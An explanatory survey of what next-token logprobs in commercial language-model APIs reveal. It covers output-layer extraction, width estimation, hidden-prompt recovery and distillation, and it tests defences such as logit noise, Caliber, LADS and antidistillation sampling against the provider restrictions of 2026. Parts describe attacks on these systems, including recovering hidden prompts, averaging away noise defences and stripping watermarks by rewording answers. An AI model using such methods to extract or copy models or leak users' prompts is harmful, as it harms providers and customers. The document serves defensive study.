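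Zhang and colleagues describe the leak as relatively minor and think an attacker would gain little from it. It could help customers notice that a provider had switched to a cheaper, less precise setup. It gives someone training a copy no information about what the model has learned.

Logprobs can leak a user's or developer's text as well as facts about the model. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) used sequences of logprobs to exactly recover 60% of hidden code prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the previous best method.

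### What a single logprob still reveals

The methods of 2024 no longer work on an API without logit bias. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's width using only the logprob an API returned for each token the model generated. They then estimated the number of layers and total size from the width and the model's response time.

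On 32 open models, the estimates of width were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right, and 12 were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%.

The method was also far more expensive. Ellis and colleagues found that it needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $600,000 at $3 per million tokens. Carlini and colleagues found the exact width of GPT-3.5-turbo for $800 or less. The newer method also doesn't recover the output layer.

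Text alone, without logprobs, can also give a rough, indirect estimate of a model's parameter count. Ellis and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Li that uses obscure factual questions. Larger models can memorise more facts, so researchers can estimate a closed model's size by comparing its accuracy with that of open models of known size.

### What this gives someone who wants to adapt or copy a model

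None of these discoveries lets a customer fine-tune a closed model, and the output layer is only a small part of what someone would need to copy one. If GPT-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and 7 billion parameters, its output layer would hold about 410 million of those parameters, or 6%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer.

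*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) offers an explanation for this limit. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the output layer could be changed without affecting any output. Networks with different numbers of neurons could also produce identical outputs. No set of queries could reveal which version the developer had used. Khilar hasn't proved that the same is true of real language models.

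This limit would at most prevent an outsider from recovering the original weights. It doesn't rule out a faithful copy, because a student with different weights but the same outputs would be just as useful. The student also doesn't need to have the same width as the teacher, as the theory of the softmax bottleneck showed.

The subspace could also help with distillation by reducing the number of API calls needed to obtain complete lists of logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, knowing the subspace would reduce the calls needed for each new list from at least 20,000 to about 800. Training a student on complete lists for 2,000 answers of 150 tokens each would still take about 240 million calls, compared with 2,000 for the answers alone. In the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues, a student needed only 2,000 written solutions to recover nearly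 all of its teacher's advantage.

It is less clear whether the output layer itself would speed up distillation, and Carlini and colleagues left its uses to future work. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) tried one such use. They recovered the output layer of distilGPT-2, an open model with about 81 million parameters, and built it into student models with four to eight layers. They kept the recovered layer fixed and trained the other layers to match the teacher's outputs on Wikipedia text.

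The student with as many layers as the teacher had a perplexity of 1,959, compared with 1,826 for the teacher. The researchers also report a cosine similarity of 0.977 between the two models' internal representations, and conclude that an outsider could closely replicate a production-grade model.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. Gharami and colleagues didn't train any students without the recovered layer, so their results can't show whether it helped. The teacher's perplexity of 1,826 means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 1,826 equally likely tokens. This is extremely poor for a working language model on Wikipedia articles, so the teacher or the evaluation was probably faulty. Matching this teacher closely shows little about copying a capable model.

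The cosine similarity is also hard to interpret, because even the four-layer student reached 0.973. The method assumes that each reply contains more logits than the model's width, which means at least 769 for distilGPT-2, but OpenAI's API returns at most 20 logprobs per token.

Developers who own both the teacher and student models often start the student with parts copied from the teacher, so a recovered layer could plausibly save some training. But copying can also make the student worse. In *Extracting General-use Transformers for Low-resource Languages via Knowledge Distillation* (2025), researchers trained small single-language students from a large multilingual model. Starting with the teacher's embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, lowered the student's score by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the copied layer fixed during training lowered it by 0.127. The researchers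 suggest that copying may be less useful when the student needs only part of what the teacher's embeddings represent, which could also apply to an outsider who wants a closed model's skill at one task.

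## Tests of defences that limit or alter scores

The extraction of OpenAI's output layers relied on API options that a provider can change. Carlini and colleagues therefore listed several ways to prevent it or make it more expensive, though most of them would also make the API less useful to honest customers.

### Separating logit bias from logprobs

The simplest proposal is to remove logit bias, but customers use it to keep answers within a required format, and researchers have used it to imitate fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would also stop the extraction while preserving some of these uses. Customers could still keep a word out of an answer, but couldn't make it slightly more or less likely.

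A milder option is to refuse any request that uses both logit bias and logprobs. Extraction is still possible but costs about ten times as much. Customers can still check the model's confidence in one request and ban a word in another, so they lose only the ability to see how a bias changes the probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues also considered two changes to the model. A provider could remove the softmax bottleneck by inserting a nonlinear step and a layer wider than the vocabulary before the logits, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last layer would hold more than 10 billion weights. A less demanding option is to disguise the width after training by adding dimensions to the output layer and filling them with noise too weak to affect the predictions much. This made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

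All of these measures protect the output layer. They don't hinder distillation, which needs only text.

### Fewer tokens and rounded numbers

Providers have shortened their lists of probabilities for years, and *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) described this as a defence against copying. A shorter list mainly hinders decode-time steering, which needs a probability for every token that the small model might promote. It does less to prevent copying if the API also returns text, because student models learned more from text than from even full logits in the experiments by Nie and colleagues.

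Most customers who use logprobs to check confidence need them for only a few tokens, but a short list can leave out the answer they care about. This happened with a small share of the questions when Liu, Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5.

Rounding keeps the list but makes each number less exact. If a better prompt raises the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to 0.62, the improvement shows at two decimal places but not at one, where both values round to 0.6. A customer who accepts any answer above 0.9 would hardly notice the rounding.

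Tramèr and colleagues tested whether rounding scores would stop their equation-solving method. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on copies of softmax classifiers. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries. For some decision trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the method. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two places didn't hinder the copying of image classifiers. Even when the classifier returned only zeros and ones, the copies were more than 80% accurate. These were all small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

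Storing a model's weights less precisely doesn't protect it either. Carlini and colleagues reduced the weights of Llama-7B from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

### Adding noise to logits

Enough noise can hide the output layer. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested this on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096. They assumed that the outsider receives every logit, which is more than production APIs return. The width was still clearly visible with noise of size 0.1 on half the tokens, but no longer visible with noise of size 1.

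The table shows what some versions of the defence cost. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the overlap is the share of the 50 most likely tokens that stayed the same:

| Change to the logits | MMLU | Perplexity | Top-50 overlap | Width hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.40 | 100% | No |
| Random noise on a quarter of tokens | 55.3% | 3.58 | 85% | Yes |
| Random noise on half of tokens | 53.7% | 3.74 | 76% | Yes |
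| Increase of 2 on a random half of tokens | 49.3% | 4.49 | 66% | Yes |
| Softplus, then random noise on a quarter | 56.6% | 3.37 | 94% | Yes |

The softplus function squashes low logits together but keeps all logits in the same order. Boyle and colleagues prefer this version because it hardly affects the test results. But the total variation distance between the altered and original probabilities averaged 0.50, so the altered probabilities would badly mislead a customer who used them to check confidence. The perplexity test also used a temperature of 0.1, at which the model nearly always picks its most likely token, so the text might suffer more at ordinary temperatures.

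Boyle and colleagues tested whether outsiders could remove the noise. Averaging about 40 replies to the same prompt began to undo the protection when the provider drew new noise for every request. The protection held beyond 50 replies if the noise instead depended on the prompt and a secret key, so that identical prompts always received identical noise. They also designed attacks for the softplus versions. The versions with a constant offset failed, while the one with random noise withstood every attack they tried.

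### Caliber

Wang and colleagues designed Caliber, a defence that uses noise to make distillation less rewarding. They assume that the provider returns a score for every possible answer, and that an outsider with an ordinary subscription trains a student model on those scores. The outsider knows the subject of the task but not the model's design or training data. The provider can't reliably distinguish copying from heavy legitimate use, so it keeps accounts open when a detector flags them and adds noise only for those accounts.

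Caliber adds an independent random number to each logit. The same amount of noise affects models differently, so Caliber scales it to the typical gap between a model's two highest logits. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, that gap is 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 would put B above A about a quarter of the time. The provider chooses how much accuracy a flagged account should keep, then uses a curve fitted to the model to find the amount of noise needed.

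Wang and colleagues tested this on eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one model that handles both images and text, and 25 combinations of image classifiers and datasets. Accuracy was within about 1% of the target on average. Using one curve for all the models on a task was less precise. The average errors were 4% to 9% on models that weren't used to fit the curve.

They then trained copies using the altered scores. The language models answered MMLU questions, with 12,042 queries for training, and the image classifiers sorted pictures into 100 categories. The last three columns show accuracy when the teacher kept 95%, 85% or 75% of its usual accuracy:

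| Model | Before distillation | Clean scores | 95% | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.2 | 53.1 |
| Copy, 0.5B | 44.1 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| Copy, 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Copy, 3B | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Teacher, ResNet-110 | – | 64.0 | 60.7 | 54.3 | 47.2 |
| Copy, ResNet-56 | – | 59.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
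| Copy, ResNet-110 | – | 61.0 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 50.2 |
| Copy, VGG-16 | – | 60.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 51.5 |

At the 75% setting, distillation no longer helped the two larger student language models. But the defence reduced the 3-billion-parameter copy's accuracy by only 4.9 points, while a legitimate customer whose account was flagged would see accuracy fall by 18.9 points. The image copies also ended up more accurate than the altered teacher, because training on many examples averages out some of the noise. Wang and colleagues estimate that this averaging removes about 40% of the damage.

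They also tested an outsider who knows about the noise and averages repeated replies to the same input. In a new run with a ResNet-110 teacher, the copy's accuracy rose from 50.0% with one reply per image to 56.9% with four and 60.4% with 16, close to the 60.5% reached without a defence. With noise fixed for each input, 16 replies gave 50.3%. They prove that if the noise is fresh each time, reducing its variance for one input by a given factor takes at least that many queries. This doesn't establish a minimum number of queries for training a copy, and they accept that fixed noise doesn't stop every kind of averaging.

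How much the defence affects legitimate users depends on the detector, because accounts it doesn't flag receive normal scores. A flagged customer who uses all the scores is affected even at mild settings, while one who reads only the top answer is affected only when that answer changes. Wang and colleagues recommend against using the defence in safety-critical services. They didn't test it on free-form writing, which matters more for copying a chat model.

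### Limits per account

A provider can also limit how many requests an account makes. This hinders methods such as steering, which needs a separate call for every token. It is less effective against distillation from text, because 2,000 written solutions were enough in Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and many legitimate customers request more than that.

Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit on the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt. The limit can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. The provider would also have to keep track of every user's prompts and pool them across accounts, which creates a privacy risk.

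*Let Them Steal* (2026) describes defences that leave the model's answers unchanged but make the caller's computer do extra work for each query.

Detectors look for suspicious patterns in prompts. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an account is either entirely legitimate or entirely devoted to copying. Real traffic can mix the two. Carlini and colleagues warn that such detectors are often vulnerable to attack. A weak detector is also a problem for Caliber, which adds noise only to flagged accounts.

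### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), by Diao and colleagues, is meant to counter distillers who spread their requests over many accounts. It controls the random numbers the model uses to pick tokens, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and needs no detector.

Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks A if the number is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and C otherwise. If 50 accounts send the same prompt and get independent numbers, their combined responses show roughly how likely each token is. If all 50 get the number 0.7, every response is B, and the 50 responses reveal no more than one would.

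The provider sorts prompts into groups with similar meanings and counts each account's requests in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers. Someone with one account gets a new draw every time, just as they would without the defence, while different accounts asking similar questions get matching draws.

Diao and colleagues give an upper bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data. If all accounts share their randomness completely, adding accounts no longer reduces this bound. With 50 accounts, the bound is then about seven times as high as it would be if their randomness were independent. For real prompts, the theorem helps only if the task falls into far fewer groups than the distiller has accounts.

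The language experiments used between 7,500 and 20,000 groups, so they don't closely match that condition. The teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, and it answered ten wordings of each prompt. Prompts in the same group shared their randomness 70% of the time, to allow for sorting errors. The table shows the students' accuracy:

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | LADS |
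|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence reduced the benefit of distillation, but the students still kept 56% to 81% of their usual gains. In an image experiment with 50 accounts, the effect depended heavily on how much of the randomness the accounts shared and how accurately the provider sorted the requests. The experiment measured how much the student's images differed from real ones, so lower scores were better. The student's score rose only from 8.5 to 9.2 when shared randomness and sorting accuracy were both 70%, but it rose to 21.1 when both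 were 90% and to 29.8 when both were 100%.

Diao and colleagues tested sorting errors but not a distiller who knows about LADS and adapts to it, and they acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against one. They tested the student language models straight after fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. The defence would mainly disadvantage legitimate groups that use many accounts, such as researchers running large evaluations, because they would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving these groups separate access without the defence. A provider would have to limit logprobs separately, since LADS does not change the probabilities.

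### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the probabilities themselves, so that the model's reasoning becomes poor training material. The provider doesn't know which student an outsider will train, so it uses a proxy student of its own. It makes a second copy of the proxy with weights moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. At each step, it computes:

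adjusted score = teacher's logprob / temperature + λ × (worsened proxy's logprob − proxy's logprob) / ε

Here ε is the size of the change to the weights and λ sets the strength of the defence. The defence raises the probability of tokens that the worsened proxy favours, because training on them should push a student in the same harmful direction. The calculation resembles proxy-tuning, with the provider using the small models to steer its own large one.

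The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. On mathematics, the teacher could keep about 70% accuracy while training on its text left the student worse than before. When Savani and colleagues raised the sampling temperature instead, they got the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, which suggests that the provider doesn't need to guess the student's design exactly.

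The harm to users is greater than the teacher's accuracy suggests. One teacher still scored 70.8%, but in one example its reasoning began with unrelated words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help with sales calculations before it gave a correct solution. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

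Javaheri and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning undoes the effects of the low and moderate settings on the student. Even the moderate setting reduced the teacher's performance by 30%. The high setting did lasting harm to the student but reduced the teacher's performance by 86%, so few customers would want the service.

Another option is to rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that this reduced a student model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to about 10%, close to random guessing.

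These results are hard to compare because they come from different models, tasks and numbers of queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, built a common test of ten defences, including antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting, against six ways of copying a model from text alone. A defence's effectiveness varied with the method of copying. Some defences add hidden marks to the teacher's answers so that the provider can recognise a copy later, and the researchers also tested outsiders who reword the answers to remove these marks. Weakening the marks this way could also make the copy less capable.

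## What providers expose and what they have withdrawn

OpenAI already uses some of the simpler defences. It caps the number of logprobs in each reply, prevents logit bias from changing them, and doesn't offer them for some of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, as the company's most capable model at the time, and lists logprobs among the features the model doesn't support. These restrictions also affect customers who never intended to copy anything. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which was the official way to adapt its models.

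### API outputs in late 2026

The first table shows what the main providers offered in October and November 2026. The entries for OpenAI and Google come mainly from their own documentation and announcements. The others come from published experiments, with the year in brackets. A question mark means the current position is unconfirmed, and the provider may well offer the output.

| Provider | Logprobs | Logit bias | Embeddings | Other scores | Official fine-tuning |
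|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20 per token, on some models | −100 to 100, on some models | Yes | Moderation scores, Decisions API | No new self-serve jobs from January 6, 2027 |
| Google | On some models; maximum ? | ? | ? | Decisions API | ? |
| Alibaba | Top 5 on Qwen-Plus (2025) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Cohere | ? | ? | Yes (2024) | ? | ? |
| Mistral | ? | ? | Yes (2026) | ? | ? |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

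Google sells its models through the Gemini API and its cloud service, Vertex AI, and the two may offer different options.

Support also varies between models from the same company. OpenAI warns in its API reference that the available options depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and that a request for 20 logprobs may return fewer. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that no clear official document showed which settings each GPT-5 model accepts.

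The second table therefore lists OpenAI's models separately. Most forum posts come from users, so they show how the API behaved when someone tried it, not what the company has stated.

| OpenAI model | Logprobs | Evidence | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Yes | Researchers' tests | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | No | Users' reports | December 11, 2026 |
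| GPT-5.1 | Some, with reasoning off | Users' tests | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Some, with reasoning off | Users' tests | None announced |
| GPT-5.6 family | ? | – | None announced |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's changelog | None announced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's guide | None announced |
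| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | ? | – | None announced |

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5.1. Both let customers switch reasoning off, so customers who depend on logprobs can probably keep them, but only by doing so. For GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reasons.

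### How OpenAI's logprobs changed

In the 2024 experiments on GPT-3.5, researchers could see the five most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI now shows up to 20, so it has become more open on this measure. Since then, it has mainly restricted which models return logprobs and how logprobs interact with other features.

Around March 2024, after researchers had used logit bias and logprobs together to extract output layers, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it reports. Suppose again that tokens A, B and C have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a caller adds 1 to B. A and B then each have a probability of 0.47, and the API would previously have reported a logprob of −0.76 for both. After the change, the model still samples with the bias, but the API reports the original logprobs of −0.41 for A and −1.41 for B.

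Honest customers lose little, because they can still calculate the effect on visible tokens. If a customer bans C, for example, the original logprobs are enough to work out that A's probability has risen from 0.67 to 0.73. But a caller can no longer push a hidden token into the visible list to find its original probability, which the extraction required. The change is therefore better targeted than removing either feature.

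OpenAI's restrictions became broader with its reasoning models. According to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview, the first of the o1 series. GPT-5 followed the same pattern in August 2025. A user who tested the options of GPT-5 Chat, a non-reasoning variant, one by one reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it supported logit bias but not logprobs. Non-reasoning models from the previous generation still offered logprobs. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, another user confirmed that requesting 20 logprobs worked on GPT-4.1 nano.

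Logprobs became partly available again with GPT-5.1. Users found that the model returned them when reasoning was switched off, which was its default setting. OpenAI's changelog for November 13, 2025 describes this new setting but doesn't mention logprobs.

Logprob support was inconsistent across the later GPT-5 models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five logprobs per position. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 could return one, but requesting two or more caused a server error. Another user later got 20 logprobs per position from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

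These errors look more like faults than policy. According to the same thread, OpenAI's API has a specific message for models that don't allow logprobs, and another that says reasoning models don't support them. But the users received a generic message about retrying or contacting support.

OpenAI made the rule official with GPT-6. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs and custom temperatures from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. Customers who want logprobs from a GPT-6 model therefore have to use a weaker model with reasoning turned off, which is its weakest mode.

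### The reasons companies give and the reasons others infer

Only the 2024 change has a clear public explanation. Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, reported that OpenAI and Google had changed their APIs in response to the extraction research. For GPT-6, OpenAI's guide and changelog list the lack of logprobs as a limitation without explaining it.

Outsiders have suggested several motives for this restriction. One forum user thought, without offering evidence, that OpenAI had been running a separate calculation to produce logprobs that hid information about special tokens, and had probably decided to stop. Outsiders more often suspect that OpenAI fears distillation. This is plausible, since richer outputs can improve a student model, but OpenAI hasn't given it as the reason.

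There is also a technical explanation that doesn't involve secrecy. A reasoning model writes its answer after a long reasoning trace, so the answer's logprob depends on what the trace has already concluded. Suppose a model concludes A in 70% of its attempts and B in the other 30%, then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. Every reply will look 99% certain despite the disagreement between attempts. A customer who took the 0.99 as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

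Logprobs for the reasoning would show more of this uncertainty. However, a logprob list includes the tokens it scores, so it would reveal the reasoning trace, which OpenAI returns only in encrypted form. A provider that hides the trace therefore cannot return logprobs for most of what a reasoning model writes.

OpenAI removed both logprobs and custom temperatures from reasoning requests. Setting the temperature doesn't by itself reveal hidden probabilities, which suggests that secrecy wasn't the only motive. The company may also have wanted to support fewer modes, though this too is a guess.

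### Probabilities for fixed questions

In October 2026, OpenAI introduced a different way to get a probability. Its guide *Decisions* describes an API that checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores text or images against a rubric. The caller writes the question and the permitted answers, so the reply contains no free-form text.

*OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes the API's three types of answer. A "predicate" is the estimated probability that a condition is true, a "choice" is one of the caller's options, and a "score" is a position on a scale of ordered levels. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked the API whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

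According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the service runs GPT-6 Luna up to ten times as fast as the ordinary API does. Willison gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. One request can contain 400 questions, twice as many as when the service launched.

Google released a similar service in November. Its model, Gemini Decision 1, assigns probabilities to the caller's options instead of writing text (AlternativeTo, *Google launches new Gemini Decisions API for better decision-making in AI applications*, 2026). Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, advertise up to 1,000 questions in one pass and describe the results as calibrated. If that is right, about nine in ten answers given a probability of 0.9 should be correct.

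The two services may differ in how informative their probabilities are. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification*, cites Willison's finding that OpenAI's model answered yes-or-no questions with exactly 0 or 1, while Gemini gave values such as 0.92 and 0.05. If OpenAI's model always did this, its predicate would be no more informative than a label. But the cloud storage company Box reported using the service to classify documents and sending the less certain cases to human reviewers, so customers must be getting some measure of confidence.

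For classification, these services replace much of what customers used logprobs for, and they avoid the problem of options falling outside the top 20. They don't show how confident a chat model was in its answer. A company could ask GPT-6 Luna whether an answer from GPT-6 Astra is correct, but the result would be Luna's assessment rather than a measure of Astra's confidence.

Outsiders can't use probabilities for a few chosen options to steer a chat model during decoding or recover its output layer, because these probabilities don't reveal the next-token distribution. But outsiders could use a rubric score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Whether the score is a good reward depends on the judgement of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in its family.

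In June 2026, OpenAI also expanded access to moderation scores by letting customers request them for a prompt and its answer in the same call that generates the answer. The company increasingly sells scores for specific purposes while giving less information about how its strongest models select words.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI spent several years expanding its fine-tuning service before deciding to close it. According to its changelog, it added preference fine-tuning in December 2024 and reinforcement fine-tuning on May 7, 2025, and extended preference fine-tuning to the GPT-4.1 family that June. The changelog lists no fine-tuning for GPT-5 or any later model.

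On May 7, 2026, exactly a year after launching reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 just before the fine-tuning deadline can use the result for little more than a week.

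Some customers may have longer through Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 schedule, Microsoft (2026) planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027. For GPT-4.1, it planned to allow fine-tuning until the base model retired and to keep the fine-tuned versions running for another year. However, new customers had to sign up by the end of March 2026.

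OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers by saying that newer models have less need of fine-tuning, according to a summary by Tessl, a company that sells tools for reviewing AI-written code. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a forum user suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money. The two explanations could both be true, since a service that fewer customers need is harder to justify.

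The official reason fits some of the evidence. Methods that use written feedback to rewrite prompts substantially improved GPT-4.1 mini without changing its weights. The reason is less convincing for customers who need an unusual style or format, where fine-tuning or logits gave larger gains than prompts alone. These customers can still fine-tune an open model, so OpenAI's closures make open models more attractive to the customers who most want to adapt a model.

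OpenAI shut down 16 embedding models on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page. Vectors from different models aren't normally comparable, so customers who moved to the recommended replacement had to embed their documents again and retrain any classifiers built on the old vectors.

### What withholding costs

The most common complaint is the loss of a simple measure of confidence. The user who started the thread about GPT-5 had used logprobs to judge how reliable a system's answers from retrieved documents were. After switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the user had to remove this check and asked others for an alternative. Microsoft's speech transcription documentation describes logprobs as a way to understand the model's confidence. OpenAI plans a February 2027 shutdown of the transcription models that offer them.

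Customers can instead ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. Estimating a probability near 0.9 with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 36 answers. Older models could give several answers in one request, but newer ones don't allow this, so the customer has to submit the prompt each time. Sending a 10,000-token prompt to GPT-6 Sol costs $0.02 for input, so sending it 36 times costs $0.72, or about $0.10 with caching. That is manageable for occasional checks but significant for a service that handles millions of questions.

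For a reasoning model, repeated answers may also be a better measure than the logprob. In the earlier example, they would show that the model chooses A only 70% of the time, despite the logprob of 0.99. Losing logprobs therefore matters more for quick classification than for long reasoning.

Evaluation is also harder without logprobs. Researchers can score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, but without logprobs they need many more samples to make the same comparison. Other evaluations were never possible through OpenAI's chat API. For instance, calculating a model's perplexity on a document requires a logprob for every token in the document, but the API reports logprobs only for tokens the model writes.

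Logprobs have their clearest advantage in detecting unannounced model changes, because text-based checks were less accurate and cost about a thousand times as much. Customers can't run the logprob test on GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI is also phasing out the "system fingerprint", a code its chat API has returned to help customers notice when the software or hardware behind a model has changed. OpenAI now marks this code as deprecated, along with the setting meant to make repeated answers match.

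Models do change after release. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and advised customers to rerun their evaluations. In February, it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were the same. OpenAI announced both changes, and the earlier monitoring study found no suspected silent changes at its endpoints. But customers without logprobs have to rely more on such announcements.

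In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only a system's outputs can miss failures and may draw misleading conclusions about their causes. With access to the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings and test how it behaves after fine-tuning. The paper also calls for giving auditors information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

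Top-20 logprobs provide hardly any of this. Restoring them to every customer would make some tests cheaper, but auditors would still have far less access than Casper and colleagues recommend. They also propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks, which are possible only if the developer knows who the auditors are. The need for better audits is therefore mainly a reason to give auditors special access, not to show logprobs to the public.

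### The case for restriction

Providers have reason to be cautious about releasing a new kind of output because its risks may be unclear at first. Carlini and colleagues, for example, took about three years to realise that their extraction idea would work on production chat models. A provider that withholds logprobs can restore them later, but it can't take back data that outsiders have already collected.

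Removing the link between logprobs and logit bias made extraction harder but not impossible. Ellis and colleagues could still estimate a model's width from a single logprob per token, though their method is too expensive and inaccurate to be much of a threat today. It does show that an output that seemed harmless after a fix can still reveal something about the model, and a later method might be cheaper.

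Logprobs can also expose customers' text. Many businesses build products around a hidden prompt, and researchers have reconstructed such prompts from logprobs. Finer scores can help people search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. In both cases, the people at risk may not benefit from the feature.

Logits also help outsiders train a copy in some settings, particularly when the teacher model scores the student's own writing. OpenAI's API doesn't return such scores, and a provider might reasonably continue to withhold them, because each additional feature would bring outsiders closer to the conditions in which logits helped most.

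Offering logprobs also takes engineering work. The erratic behaviour of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 shows that a working model doesn't automatically produce reliable logprobs. The provider has to keep them correct through every software change and explain what they mean in each mode. If most customers only want to classify a document or flag an uncertain answer, a dedicated service may meet their needs better and reveal less.

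The main weakness of this case is that text alone is enough for most copying, as the mathematics experiment by Nie and colleagues suggested. Withholding logprobs protects the output layer and some details of the model's behaviour, but does much less to protect the skills competitors are most likely to want.

On the evidence so far, separating logprobs from logit bias is easy to defend, because it stopped a demonstrated attack while taking little away from customers. Banning logprobs entirely for a model's final answers is harder to justify as protection against copying. A better argument for the ban is that logprobs are a poor guide to a reasoning model's true confidence, but providers could explain that in their documentation and let customers decide whether to use them.

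Providers could also limit access to approved users. OpenAI already does this with its specialised biology and cybersecurity models. Since November 2026, it has also given approved organisations free access to a classifier that scores images that may show child sexual abuse, to help them decide which to review first. A similar arrangement could give auditors and researchers logprobs from the strongest models. However, ordinary developers who used logprobs to measure a model's confidence would still lack them, and the provider would choose who examines its models.

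### Why this concerns only closed models

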